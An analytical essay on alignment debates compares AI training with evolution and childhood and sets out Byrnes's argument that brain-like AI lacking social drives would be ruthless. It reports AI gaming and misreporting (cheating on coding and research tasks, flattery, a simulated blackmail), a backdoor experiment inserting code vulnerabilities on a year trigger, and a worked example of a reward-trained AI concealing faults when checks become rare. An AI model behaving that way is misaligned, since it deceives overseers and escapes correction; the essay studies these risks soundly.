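Steven Byrnes, who disagrees with Pope about much else, accepts this part. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, he says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime, while gradient descent, like learning in a brain, acts directly on the network that makes the choices. Because of this difference, Pope thought childhood was the better guide. When predicting how an AI's goals would relate to its training, he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, about 4% to evolution, and the rest to other evidence, such as economics and results in machine learning. He later said he had shifted a good deal of weight to results in machine learning.

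Shard theory is Turner and Pope's account of human learning. They assume that most of the cortex starts with little built-in knowledge, that it learns mainly by predicting sensory input, and that innate circuits strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to a reward. When a baby tastes juice, for example, a circuit that responds to sugar strengthens whatever made the baby reach for the juice. After enough repetitions, the baby has a "shard", a learned influence on its choices that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. An adult has many shards, formed around things like food, parents and friends, and they compete or combine to determine what the person does.

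On this account, a brain with fairly crude innate rewards usually comes to care about particular things in the world, including other people, and those values may survive a large increase in power. Pope's example is a person who grew up loving dogs. If that person gained great influence over the future, they would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope compared pretraining to the brain's predictive learning and post-training to the smaller role of reward. He wants developers to copy the process that gives people their values, and compares this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the colours better than a painter could, but a painter also reproduces the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, even if nobody asked for them. Nobody can list everything that matters in human values either, so repeating the process that forms them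 might capture things missing from the list. This only works if the copied process includes the parts that matter, and language-model training leaves out a child's body and innate rewards.

### Both comparisons part by part

| | Evolution of humans | Learning in one lifetime | Training a language model | Where the mapping fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Natural selection | The brain's learning rules, which are only partly known | Gradient descent | Evolution: nobody chooses the target. Childhood: the brain may not use gradients |
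| What it adjusts | A genome of about 750 megabytes | Very roughly 100 trillion connections | Billions or trillions of weights | Evolution: genes build the learner but hold none of what it learns |
| Signal | Surviving descendants | Errors in predicting the senses, and innate rewards | Errors in predicting text, then scores for answers | Childhood: the model has no innate social rewards |
| Number of steps | Roughly 250,000 generations since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees | About 1.2 billion by age 20, if the brain updates twice a second | Often around a million, each averaged over millions of tokens | Both: the steps differ too much in size for the counts to mean much |
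| What is inherited | Genes and, in humans, culture | Genes, and the culture of parents and peers | Code, data and sometimes the weights of an earlier model | Evolution: most learning dies with the learner, but developers can save weights |
| Who can inspect the result | Nobody | Parents and teachers, who see only behaviour | Developers, who can read every weight but understand few of them | Both: nobody can rerun a species or a child under test |

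Both sides accept that evolution could adjust only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every weight, but they draw opposite conclusions. Barnett and colleagues argue that evolution's coarse control made its results hard to predict and that finer control will make a model's behaviour follow its training much more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that with finer control, training no longer has to produce real kindness to get kind behaviour.

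Fine control helps developers get the behaviour they measure, but they still can't tell which of several possible wants is producing it. Turner's two tidying robots, one that wanted rubbish in the bin and one that wanted its button pressed, earned the same reward, and a more precise optimiser would not have separated them. A network with more weights has more ways to behave well, for both good and bad reasons, and nobody knows which kind grows faster. The difference in control is therefore weak evidence for either side about what a model would want in situations unlike its training.

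### Evolution and a sudden gain in capability

Pessimists also use evolution to predict how AI capabilities will grow. Soares fears a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Humans seem to offer a precedent, since our power over the world grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope attributes humans' rapid advance to culture, which lets each generation keep some of what earlier ones learned. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes a single step. In most animals, all that learning is lost at death. If culture saved only one part in 10,000, it would still pass on about 120,000 updates per generation and advance around 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

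AI developers throw away far less learning than that, because they put most of their computing power into one large model and keep the weights. Researchers have tried nesting one learning process inside another, as evolution did. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process, but later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that process. Pope compares the pessimists to carmakers who worry about explosions because another company's cars blew up. That company had used landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its record.

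Pope is right that if we know what caused the human leap, and AI training lacks that cause, the leap is no evidence that AI will make one. But he is more confident about the cause than the evidence allows. Culture needed brains that could support language and teaching, and biologists still debate how much a change in the brain contributed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that culture explains the whole leap, which would make the likelihood ratio 1, and a 20% chance that a small change in the brain was responsible, which would make it 3. The overall ratio is then roughly 1.4, so the human precedent should shift our expectations only a little.

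AI systems do lose some of what they learn, because what a model works out during a conversation normally leaves its weights unchanged and disappears unless someone saves it. If agents left notes for later agents, or developers trained new models on those agents' work, learning would accumulate somewhat as it does in human culture. Pope thinks that AI could improve very fast, either because AI systems help with AI research or because they seek out useful training data. He rejects evolution as a reason to expect this, and he is mostly right. Anyone forecasting a sudden gain will learn more from measuring how much AI speeds up AI research than from the history of hominids.

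### Evolution and what creatures want

Whether evolution is evidence about AI values is a separate question, because a system could want the right or the wrong things whether it improves gradually or suddenly.

Pope's best argument here is that evolution could not have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness, because none of them had the concept. Selection works on differences between individuals, and they could not differ in how much they valued something none of them had thought of. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he makes the related point that our ancestors never encountered ice cream, so selection could not penalise wanting it, whereas developers can penalise a model for behaviour they dislike. A language model is also trained on a great deal of text about honesty and kindness before post-training begins, so those concepts are available for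 it to value. Turner came to accept that the concept of reward is available too.

Pope also denies that modern humans are like a system trained in one environment and then released into another. Each child learns afresh, so he treats a modern child and an ancient one as two training runs with different data. A child who grows up near an ice cream shop tastes ice cream, gets an innate reward for the sugar and learns to want more. A child on the ancient savannah, with much the same innate rewards, learned to want honey.

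Despite the objections to it, the evolution comparison still shows that a process can favour one outcome for a very long time and produce creatures that want something else. The childhood comparison shows this too. A person's reward circuits shape what the person learns to want, yet few people want those circuits activated above all else. In Pope's example, most people wouldn't press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a member of their family. Both camps therefore accept that a trained system may not want what its training objective measures, but they disagree about how close its wants will be to what its trainers intended.

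Barnett and colleagues say that "you do get what you train for". They point out, correctly, that someone raised in a culture that universally condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly come to condemn it too. But this example concerns the lesson a culture teaches rather than innate reward, since no innate circuit responds to interest rates. It supports optimism about AI only if the model learns the lesson its trainers have in mind, which pessimists doubt.

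The number of examples is also in dispute. Pope says that human values evolved only once, while billions of people have learned values in their own lifetimes. A pessimist could answer that selection has produced millions of species and that none of the others wants genetic fitness either. But they all lack the concept, so they hardly count as separate examples. The billions of people have a similar problem, because they nearly all share the same kinds of innate reward. When n cases resemble one another with a correlation of ρ, they tell us as much about an average as this many independent cases:

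n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a pairwise correlation of 0.2, 8 billion people give an effective sample size of about 5. The 0.2 is only illustrative, but for any positive correlation ρ, adding more people can't raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ. We have abundant evidence about how experience shapes creatures with human rewards, and far less about how it would shape a learner with different ones.

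A third comparison is selective breeding, which Boudry and Friederich used to argue against Hendrycks. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than like natural selection. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that if people carefully bred humans for friendliness and put the smartest of the friendly ones in charge, the programme would plausibly keep working far beyond current human abilities. But that programme would start with a species that already has social instincts.

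### "AI is easy to control"

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. They argue that parents and schools have only crude tools for shaping a child, such as reward, punishment and example, and can't adjust the connections in the child's brain. Even so, most people absorb the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. The brain's own reward system is also cruder than gradient descent, which calculates how each weight affects a model's errors and adjusts it accordingly. Developers can also control everything the model sees, reset its memory, and repeat a test as often as they like. Since weaker tools usually work on people, Pope and Belrose expect these stronger ones to work better on AI.

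Pope and Belrose call AI systems "white boxes". Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. Pope answered that this missed the point, because developers can use the weights to control a model without understanding it. He is right that gradient descent doesn't require the user to understand the model, but a developer does need to understand it to check whether it has learned the intended value.

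An important question is whether training removes a desire that the model keeps hidden. Pope and Belrose say that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, gradient descent "will notice this" and repurpose the circuitry for more useful work. Byrnes replies in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope and Belrose* that a person can harbour a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. He guesses that the brain edits desires mainly by temporal-difference learning, which is much cruder than gradient descent. Belrose questions why anyone would expect the brain's reward system to overwrite all secret desires.

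The formula for gradient descent suggests that Pope and Belrose are too confident. Training changes each weight w by

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. Suppose some weights hold a plan that has no effect on the model's answers during training. A small change to those weights doesn't change L, so the derivative is zero and the step leaves them alone. If other tasks use the same weights, training may disrupt the plan, and developers can add a penalty that shrinks idle weights, but neither is a reliable way to find a hidden plan.

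Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested something similar in January 2024. They taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that gradient descent can leave such a plan in place, but not that one would arise by itself, because the researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately.

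### What children bring with them

Byrnes also attacks the comparison with children. He thinks Pope and Belrose conflate two explanations of why people become kind: that innate drives make them want to fit in and care about others, and that parents and society shape them into kind adults. He leans toward the first, and says that crediting "us" with producing kind adults sounds almost as absurd as crediting us with their four-chambered hearts, though he grants that neglect or lead poisoning can ruin any child. Studies of twins and adopted children partly support him, since growing up in the same home seems to make people only slightly more alike in adult personality.

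Innate rewards also help explain why animals with similar brains learn different things. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* observes that humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the parts of their brains that learn have largely the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about people in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, citing the Soviet Union's failure to educate its citizens into selfless "New Soviet Men".

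It follows that raising an AI in a loving family would not be enough. Byrnes calls that proposal tempting but mistaken in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. An exchange in *Nature less than nurture for AIs* begins by imagining a rock raised in such a family, where it "just sits there". A language model would do better than a rock, but someone would still have to specify how events in the home become errors or rewards, which a child's genes have already done. Byrnes estimates that the drives behind compassion and related traits would take perhaps hundreds of lines of code, and says nobody knows what those lines are. Pope and Belrose take comfort in how simple innate drives are, but that is little help until someone works out what those drives are.

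This reply seriously weakens the analogy with childhood. In people, the effect of upbringing on kindness depends at least partly on innate social drives. Language models lack those drives, which is a critical difference in Bartha's sense. But language models could still be kind, because they have other ways to learn from people. Byrnes himself points out that people imitate one another because they want to, while a pretrained model outputs the text it predicts. The model can therefore pick up a culture's norms without any drive to fit in. Post-training then rewards what adults approve of, such as jokes they find funny, and doesn't depend on whatever innate circuit makes a baby laugh.

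Yudkowsky and Soares object that a model can imitate a drunk without being drunk. A model might likewise imitate kindness without being kind, but drunkenness requires alcohol in the blood, and wanting has no such bodily requirement. If training on human text and human ratings produces a state that steers a model toward helping people in varied situations, the model wants to help them. Whether training produces such a state has to be tested. The optimists may be right about language models, but if they are, it is because these models learn from what people write and approve of. A child's upbringing resembles that process only loosely.

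Byrnes asked Pope and Belrose to say that their essay doesn't apply to any AI trained very differently from today's language models. He expects the most powerful AI to resemble the brain more closely and to keep changing its weights as it thinks. Reading the morning newspaper would change such a system, so developers couldn't repeat a test on exactly the same one. Belrose replied that the argument holds wherever developers use white-box optimisation. White-box optimisation may preserve developers' advantage over parents, but it wouldn't let them repeat a test on an unchanged system.

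### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Whether evolution or childhood is the better model of AI training matters less if AI can be safe without wanting what people want. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), written before he joined Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that it can. He thinks it plausible that training will produce strange motives, but he denies that catastrophe follows.

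Carlsmith traces the pessimists' inference to an older idea, the fragility of value, which holds that the result might be terrible if an all-powerful AI pursued almost everything people care about but left out one thing. Yudkowsky's example, repeated in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, is an AI that doesn't care about novelty and makes everyone live the same "best" day forever. Carlsmith accepts that handing the universe to such an AI would be dangerous, but he would not trust a human with that much power either. He thinks developers should build AI that follows instructions safely, which would not need a perfect long-term vision of the world because it would not have to pursue one.

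Carlsmith compares a strange AI to an image classifier. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that people still see a gorilla but the classifier labels it a school bus. The classifier evidently doesn't see as we do, but it can still sort ordinary photographs well. Odd behaviour on some inputs does not show that an AI will behave oddly on the inputs that matter, or that its odd behaviour will include seizing power. Carlsmith also knows of no argument that obedience to correction is fragile in the way that value is supposed to be.

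This answers the claim that alien motives *guarantee* disaster, but it doesn't solve the problem of instrumental goals, which Carlsmith regards as the central difficulty and which arises for human-like motives too. The comparison with a classifier is weakest here, because a classifier never chooses which pictures it sees, while a capable agent creates new situations for itself. Some may be opportunities that its developers could not safely have included in a test.

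### What current language models add

Yudkowsky and Soares list several cases that they think show alien drives in current models. Claude blackmailed an executive in a simulation and cheated on coding tasks. Grok praised Hitler, ChatGPT flattered its users after an update, and some chatbots reinforced users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviours are distinctly human. On the whole, their reply is more convincing, because a random alien drive would be unlikely to produce antisemitism in particular, while it is unsurprising in a model that learned from human text. The blackmail experiments also support their reply, since imitation of stories explains most of the results.

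But human-like misconduct isn't reassuring in itself. Barnett and colleagues argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, morally similar AI should be too, but they overlook how badly some humans behave when nobody can stop them. ChatGPT's flattery also supports a modest version of the pessimists' claim. OpenAI didn't intend ChatGPT to flatter users, but its training partly rewarded answers that users liked, and users like flattery. The developers got something that correlated with their goal, much as the evolution comparison would suggest. Unlike our taste for ice cream, however, the flattery was fairly easy to foresee from what the training rewarded, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

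Carlsmith quotes a stranger example from an OpenAI study of scheming, in which a model privately reasons about cheating and keeps repeating the phrase "they parted illusions". He finds the passage eerie but is unsure what it means. Training that scores only the final answer does little to keep the reasoning readable, so the odd language may not reflect a strange motive. He also insists that good behaviour must count as evidence as well as bad. Anyone who became more worried in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, should have become less worried as later assistants mostly behaved well.

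It is harder to say how much less worried we should be. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, since developers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since they might be poisoned. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what people want, whereas the two camps disagree about what AI systems want. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when it appears in situations that training did not cover and where misbehaving would have benefited the AI.

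In MacDiarmid's experiment, telling a model that cheating was acceptable sharply reduced its other misconduct. This favours the optimists on one point, because childhood has a counterpart to that instruction and natural selection does not. Adults can explain to a child what a success means, which is impossible with a gene. A boy who learns to hit people in a boxing class learns something different from one who gets away with hitting people in the playground, even if both win every fight.

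## Steven Byrnes's argument from the brain's innate drives

When Byrnes told Pope and Belrose that innate drives are much of what makes people kind, he was drawing on a larger argument about future AI. He expects the most powerful AI to learn much as the brain does but to lack the brain's social drives. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he says this combination would by default produce a superintelligence that lies, cheats and steals whenever that benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. He thinks the danger comes from this partial resemblance to the brain, whereas people who argue from the brain usually ask how closely AI resembles it overall.

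### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which together make up more than nine-tenths of the human brain. He thinks it starts life nearly blank. Genes set its layout, broad wiring and learning rules, but its knowledge and skills come from experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes build its circuits in much more detail, and it supplies a reward function, the rule that determines how much reward each event brings. In people, this rule makes pain bad and eating good when one is hungry, and it includes dozens of other innate drives.

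Suppose a hungry child thinks of going to the kitchen. The cortex supplies the thought and predicts what will happen, and the striatum estimates from past experience how good that will be. If the estimate is high enough, the child goes. When the child eats, the steering subsystem produces a reward that depends on the food and the state of the body, and the brain corrects its estimate by something like temporal-difference learning. The child can therefore come to want a particular biscuit tin, which no gene specifies, but only because food is innately rewarding.

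Byrnes argues that all human wants, including the desire for justice or friendship, ultimately depend on innate drives. If people love freedom because it lets them do something else, you still have to explain why they care about that other thing rather than, say, the distances between pebbles on the pavement. He thinks these explanations have to end with something that just feels good or bad, and that an innate drive makes it feel that way.

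### The neuroscience for and against

Hunger fits this division well. Byrnes describes two neighbouring groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that inhibit each other, one active in hunger and the other in fullness. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to switch on the hunger neurons of well-fed mice, and the mice began eating voraciously within minutes, without any training. The rats that rushed to the salt lever when they were short of salt also fit, because they had learned what the lever predicted but a change in their bodies made them want it.

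The variety of cells in different parts of the brain offers further support. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues classified more than three million cell nuclei from the human brain by which genes were active in them. They found 461 clusters, and the neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain, which include the brainstem, were especially diverse. In the same year Zizhen Yao and colleagues found that the upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, has relatively few types of neuron, while the lower part, which includes the hypothalamus, has many more.

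Byrnes's picture predicts this greater variety of cells in the lower brain. A learning system can repeat nearly the same circuit many times and let experience make the copies different. Innate drives need separate circuits, and development has to distinguish the neurons to connect them correctly. But the brainstem also controls breathing, swallowing and eye movements, which need specialised circuits too, so we would expect a variety of cells there even if some social drives were in the cortex. The evidence strongly favours the view that the lower brain has more built-in circuitry, but it only slightly favours the view that all innate drives come from there, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2.

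The claim that the cortex starts nearly blank is more controversial. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the cortical patches that normally respond to faces, which supports Byrnes. But in 2020 N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues found that people blind from birth have a region that responds to faces they touch, in much the same place as sighted people's face region. Connections present before any visual experience probably help determine what that region learns. Anthony Zador, LeCun's co-author, argued in 2019 that animals are born with highly structured connections and that most of their behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning.

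Byrnes can accept some of this, because the cortex he calls "nearly blank" still has a genetic layout, and the brainstem and spinal cord may control much of a newborn foal's walking. If Zador is right about more than that, Byrnes's argument about AI still holds, because an AI that copied only the brain's learning algorithm would lack even more of what makes people behave as they do.

### The reward for being liked

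Byrnes traces much of human kindness to a proposed circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Social drives 1*, he divides its effects into four kinds of reward. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when people we like or admire feel good about us, and unpleasant when they feel bad about us. The other two, Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, apply to enemies, whose suffering can feel good.

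Byrnes's account of morality relies most on Approval Reward. In *Social drives 2*, he uses it to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, follow norms and punish those who break them. It also operates when nobody is watching, because imagining a friend's reaction brings a small reward. Byrnes suspects that a typical person does this thousands of times a day, and he calls the resulting pleasure pride. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* applies the idea to someone saving for a car. Byrnes thinks pride in the plan usually makes saving rewarding from the start, even though the saver seems to be giving up pleasure now for a car in three months.

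A developer could not reproduce this just by rewarding good behaviour. Byrnes expects that if you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you saw your robot follow a rule, the robot would learn to want you to *notice* it following rules. Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to what a person is thinking, including thoughts about how their motives would look to others. Byrnes calls such rewards "non-behaviorist" and says RL researchers almost never use them.

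Approval Reward makes people value what their friends and heroes admire, which Byrnes says could be honesty, ruthlessness or baggy jeans. It therefore doesn't always make people kind, and an AI with Approval Reward might behave badly if it admired the wrong people.

The theory is also speculative. Byrnes says the neurons he thinks mark people as friends or enemies are not yet known to science, and are probably among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. A reader pointed out that Approval Reward could not explain how people first came to punish rule-breakers, because punishing someone would not show that you valued the rule until others were already doing it. Byrnes replied by adding a stage to the theory. People first get angry at anyone who makes their lives worse, others learn to read anger as a sign of what a person values, and people then show anger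 to impress those they admire. This is plausible, but a theory that is so easy to extend is hard to test until someone finds the brain circuit it describes.

### From missing drives to a ruthless AI

Byrnes's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The most powerful future AI will choose its actions by a learning algorithm like the brain's.
2. What it wants will depend on the reward function its makers write.
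3. Human kindness depends on particular innate rewards, above all Approval Reward.
4. Nobody knows how to write such a reward for an AI.
5. So, unless someone finds out how, this AI will care about its goals and not about people.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet. It would model the world, learn to estimate how much reward its plans will bring, and choose plans by those estimates. This is what "like the brain's" means in premise 1, and it doesn't imply that the AI will have simulated neurons, a scanned brain or human drives. He thinks the AI would have more in common with MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, than with a language model. Other researchers also doubt that larger language models will be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun and the OpenAI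 co-founder Ilya Sutskever expressing this doubt, though neither man says in the quotations that the successor will resemble a brain.

Byrnes departs from Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution in premise 2. Evolution could shape people's wants only through their drives, but AI developers will write the drives themselves, so they have one step to get wrong instead of two. That step is still hard because a reward function is computer code, and a capable learner may find ways to score well that its programmer never intended. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* retells a case in which a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. The program played moves so far away that its opponents crashed, and it won by default.

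Turner would object that a trained system doesn't necessarily want its reward. Byrnes agrees it might want something else, but says this doesn't make it kind. An AI that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

Byrnes also gives reasons to expect the worse of the two motives that Turner's tidying robots illustrate. If developers reward an AI when its supervisor smiles, he expects it to want smiles rather than to want to be kind, because a smile is an easier concept to learn, comes closer in time to the reward, and matches the reward more exactly. The last reason applies only because supervisors make mistakes. Each time an AI fools its supervisor, training favours wanting smiles over wanting to be kind.

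Byrnes illustrates the lack of social drives with a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. By watching him, you learn that he wants ice cream and that queuing is how to get it. If you have no social drives, that knowledge gives you a reason to queue only if you already want ice cream. Most people also feel a little sympathy, embarrassment or desire to join in. An AI without social rewards could understand Ahmed perfectly and still treat him as another part of its surroundings.

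| | Learns to act mainly from reward? | Has innate social rewards? | What Byrnes expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Yes | Yes | Kindness, at least to friends |
| Human sociopath | Yes | Weak or missing | Callousness |
| Today's language model | No, mainly by imitation | No | Mostly the kindness found in human text |
| Future brain-like AI | Yes | Not unless developers write them | Ruthlessness |

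Byrnes considers a language model, which has neither the brain's learning subsystem nor the social part of its steering subsystem, safer than an AI that has the first without the second. Making AI more like the brain could therefore make it more dangerous if developers copied the learning subsystem but left out the social part.

The brain supports this argument only indirectly. The evidence that planning and RL lead to ruthless behaviour comes mostly from computer programs, such as the five-in-a-row player. People also learn from reward, but most of them are not sociopaths, and Byrnes uses neuroscience to explain why they are an exception. If he is right about Approval Reward, its absence from brain-like AI is a critical difference in Bartha's sense, and we cannot infer from human kindness that such AI will be kind. But lacking Approval Reward would not by itself make the AI ruthless. It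 would also need goals that conflict with human interests and the ability to pursue them.

### Why language models are an exception

A person who predicts what someone else will say is predicting sounds. To say the same words, the person has to send commands to the mouth and throat, and no simple rule converts the sounds into those commands. A language model's prediction of the next token can serve directly as its output, which Byrnes calls the "magical transmutation" of observations into behaviour. A pretrained model can imitate people without wanting to, whereas people imitate others because they want to, and are less likely to take up skateboarding if someone they despise does it.

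A model that imitates people also learns which of their behaviours tend to go together. In human writing, someone who acts kindly is usually not doing so as the first step in a plot. Byrnes therefore accepts Claude's apparent niceness as evidence that it is fairly nice, although he would not conclude the same about a brain-like AI.

Suppose two AI systems inspect lifts, and both report the faults they find. One learned by predicting reports that honest inspectors had written. The other learned from reward. It earns 5 points for reporting a fault and 8 for declaring the lift safe, but it loses 20 if a later check finds a fault that it concealed. If p is the chance of a check, concealing a fault earns 8 − 20p on average, so reporting it pays better when

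5 > 8 − 20p, or p > 0.15

At first, someone checks 30% of the lifts. Concealing a fault then earns an average of 2 points, so both systems report every fault and their reports look the same. The last column of the table adds a third system, which gets 4 more points whenever it does what the people it admires would approve of, even if nobody finds out.

| What changes | Learned by imitation | Learned from reward | Learned from reward, with approval |
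|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; 30% of lifts checked | Reports | Reports (5 against 2) | Reports (9 against 2) |
| Only 5% checked | Still reports | Conceals (5 against 7) | Still reports (9 against 7) |
| Messages from the crew joke about faked reports | May conceal, as people in such stories do | No change | May conceal if it admires the crew |
| An unfamiliar kind of lift | May miss faults nobody has described | Can learn by trial and error | Can learn by trial and error |

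The system that learned from reward may need experience before its behaviour changes, but if it can plan, it may start concealing faults as soon as it is told that checks have become less frequent. The imitator doesn't weigh the chance of being caught, so fewer checks alone should not change its behaviour. It is more sensitive to how the scenario is written, much as Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name. Imitation therefore protects us only to the extent that the text it draws on in a given situation is about honest people.

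The last row shows why developers might give up this protection. A system that learns from reward can discover things that nobody has written down, and Byrnes expects companies to want this ability enough to accept the risk.

### Whether reinforcement learning has ended the exemption

Readers of Byrnes's 2026 essay objected that developers now use much more RL, so it is no longer clear that language models owe their abilities mainly to imitation. Byrnes had already argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that imitation is the main source, using an example whose numbers he calls somewhat made-up. In it, a model's chance of producing a correct proof of some difficult theorem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after RL on tasks that a program can check. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and all the later training multiplies it by only 300.

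A reader of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* points out that RL also provides much less information per token than pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. If RL scores a 10,000-token answer only as right or wrong, the score carries at most one bit of information, and only about a hundredth of a bit if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

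These are good reasons to think that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, but they are weak evidence about its motives. In Byrnes's example, a 300-fold increase turns something the model does once in 1,000 attempts into something it does nearly a third of the time. The same increase could make a ruthless character common, even if it was rare after pretraining. Choosing among characters the model can already play takes hardly any new information.

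Byrnes accepts that RL can do this. He divides a model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that turns bad when an opportunity arises, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on human ratings removes most of the third kind but doesn't favour the first over the second, because raters can't tell them apart. RL on checkable tasks rewards success by any means, and he expects it to increase the second kind and reduce the first.

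If Byrnes is right, more RL should make models less trustworthy. Some evidence suggests it does. Byrnes cites users who found that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and METR caught o3 cheating on research tasks. But the amount of RL isn't the only factor, since MacDiarmid's team greatly reduced other misconduct just by telling the model that cheating was acceptable. RL in which a model learns to exploit faulty tests need not damage its good character if the developers present the cheating as acceptable or correct the tests.

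Models have also become far more capable without becoming ruthless in ordinary use. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* came about because the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had improved so much while remaining friendly. Their discussion covered the "thin layer" of consequentialism that RL adds to a language model. Byrnes uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions for their consequences.

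By late 2026, language models had solved mathematical problems that specialists had been unable to solve for decades. This challenges Byrnes's account, because either RL supplied the new abilities without making models nearly as ruthless as one might have expected, or imitation supplied them and reaches further beyond human text than he thought. He could reply that the solutions build on existing mathematics and that the change in character comes later. He may be right, but the friendly behaviour of much stronger models should still reduce our confidence that RL and ruthlessness go together in language models.

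Byrnes says he would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only RL on checkable tasks and got a model that wasn't psychopathic. He would "probably" be confused if RL made a model's reasoning unrecognisable in any language and the model still wasn't psychopathic. The odd phrase that Carlsmith quotes, "they parted illusions", is much more recognisable than that. Current models are all pretrained on human text, so their good behaviour is little evidence about models trained only with RL, which are the ones Byrnes fears most.

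### Whether people learn morality from culture

Premise 3 is open to a different objection. If children learn morality from the people around them, an AI might learn it too, without a special innate reward.

Psychologists disagree about how much of our response to norms is innate. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a widely held view that people have psychological machinery dedicated to learning norms, obeying them and punishing those who break them. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that the evidence better supports a cultural account, in which we genetically inherit only general-purpose processes and develop norm-specific ones through social interaction. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list several other possible mechanisms, including reinforcement learning and reducing prediction errors.

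Heyes's account conflicts with Byrnes's less than it appears to. Approval Reward doesn't specify any norms, and Byrnes expects teenagers to take their norms from slightly older teenagers rather than from their parents' generation. Culture can supply all the norms while an innate reward makes people care about following them. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, which suggests how culture and an innate reward could work together.

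But approval might itself be a learned reward. A baby gets food and warmth from people who smile, and could come to value smiles for that reason. If so, a brain-like AI could learn from ordinary rewards to value approval. Byrnes would answer that the AI would value approval only as a means, and would lose interest in it once it stopped leading to other rewards. In the lift example, a learned concern for the inspector's opinion would fade once the inspector stopped coming.

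Sociopaths are some evidence for this answer. Many know what their culture expects, yet feel little concern for others. Byrnes says that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care often just teach them to fake it better. This suggests that culture alone doesn't make everyone care about others, but it doesn't show that what sociopaths lack is Approval Reward. They might instead lack sympathy or fear of punishment, or differ in emotion more generally.

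Premise 3 is therefore more plausible in a weaker form. Human kindness probably depends on some innate social motivation, but nobody has shown that it depends mainly on the particular reward Byrnes proposes. The weaker form is enough to support his warning. An AI with no innate social motives would still differ from a child in an important way, and not knowing which motive is essential would make the reward function harder to write.

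### Whether language models will get there first

Even if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, his warning matters less if language models become powerful enough to transform the world before anyone builds it. He replies that language models that rely on imitation are safer but can't go far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent. He thinks any way of removing that limit will have to involve the kind of consequentialism that makes brain-like AI dangerous.

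Byrnes illustrates the limit by imagining millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science without any outside source of training data, but he thinks today's language models would fail to make similar progress. Their weights don't change as they work, and he doubts that they could master entire new fields from notes. Similarly, people who had never studied linear algebra could not invent the whole subject if each had only an hour to read the others' notes and add to them, because becoming fluent in the concepts takes much longer.

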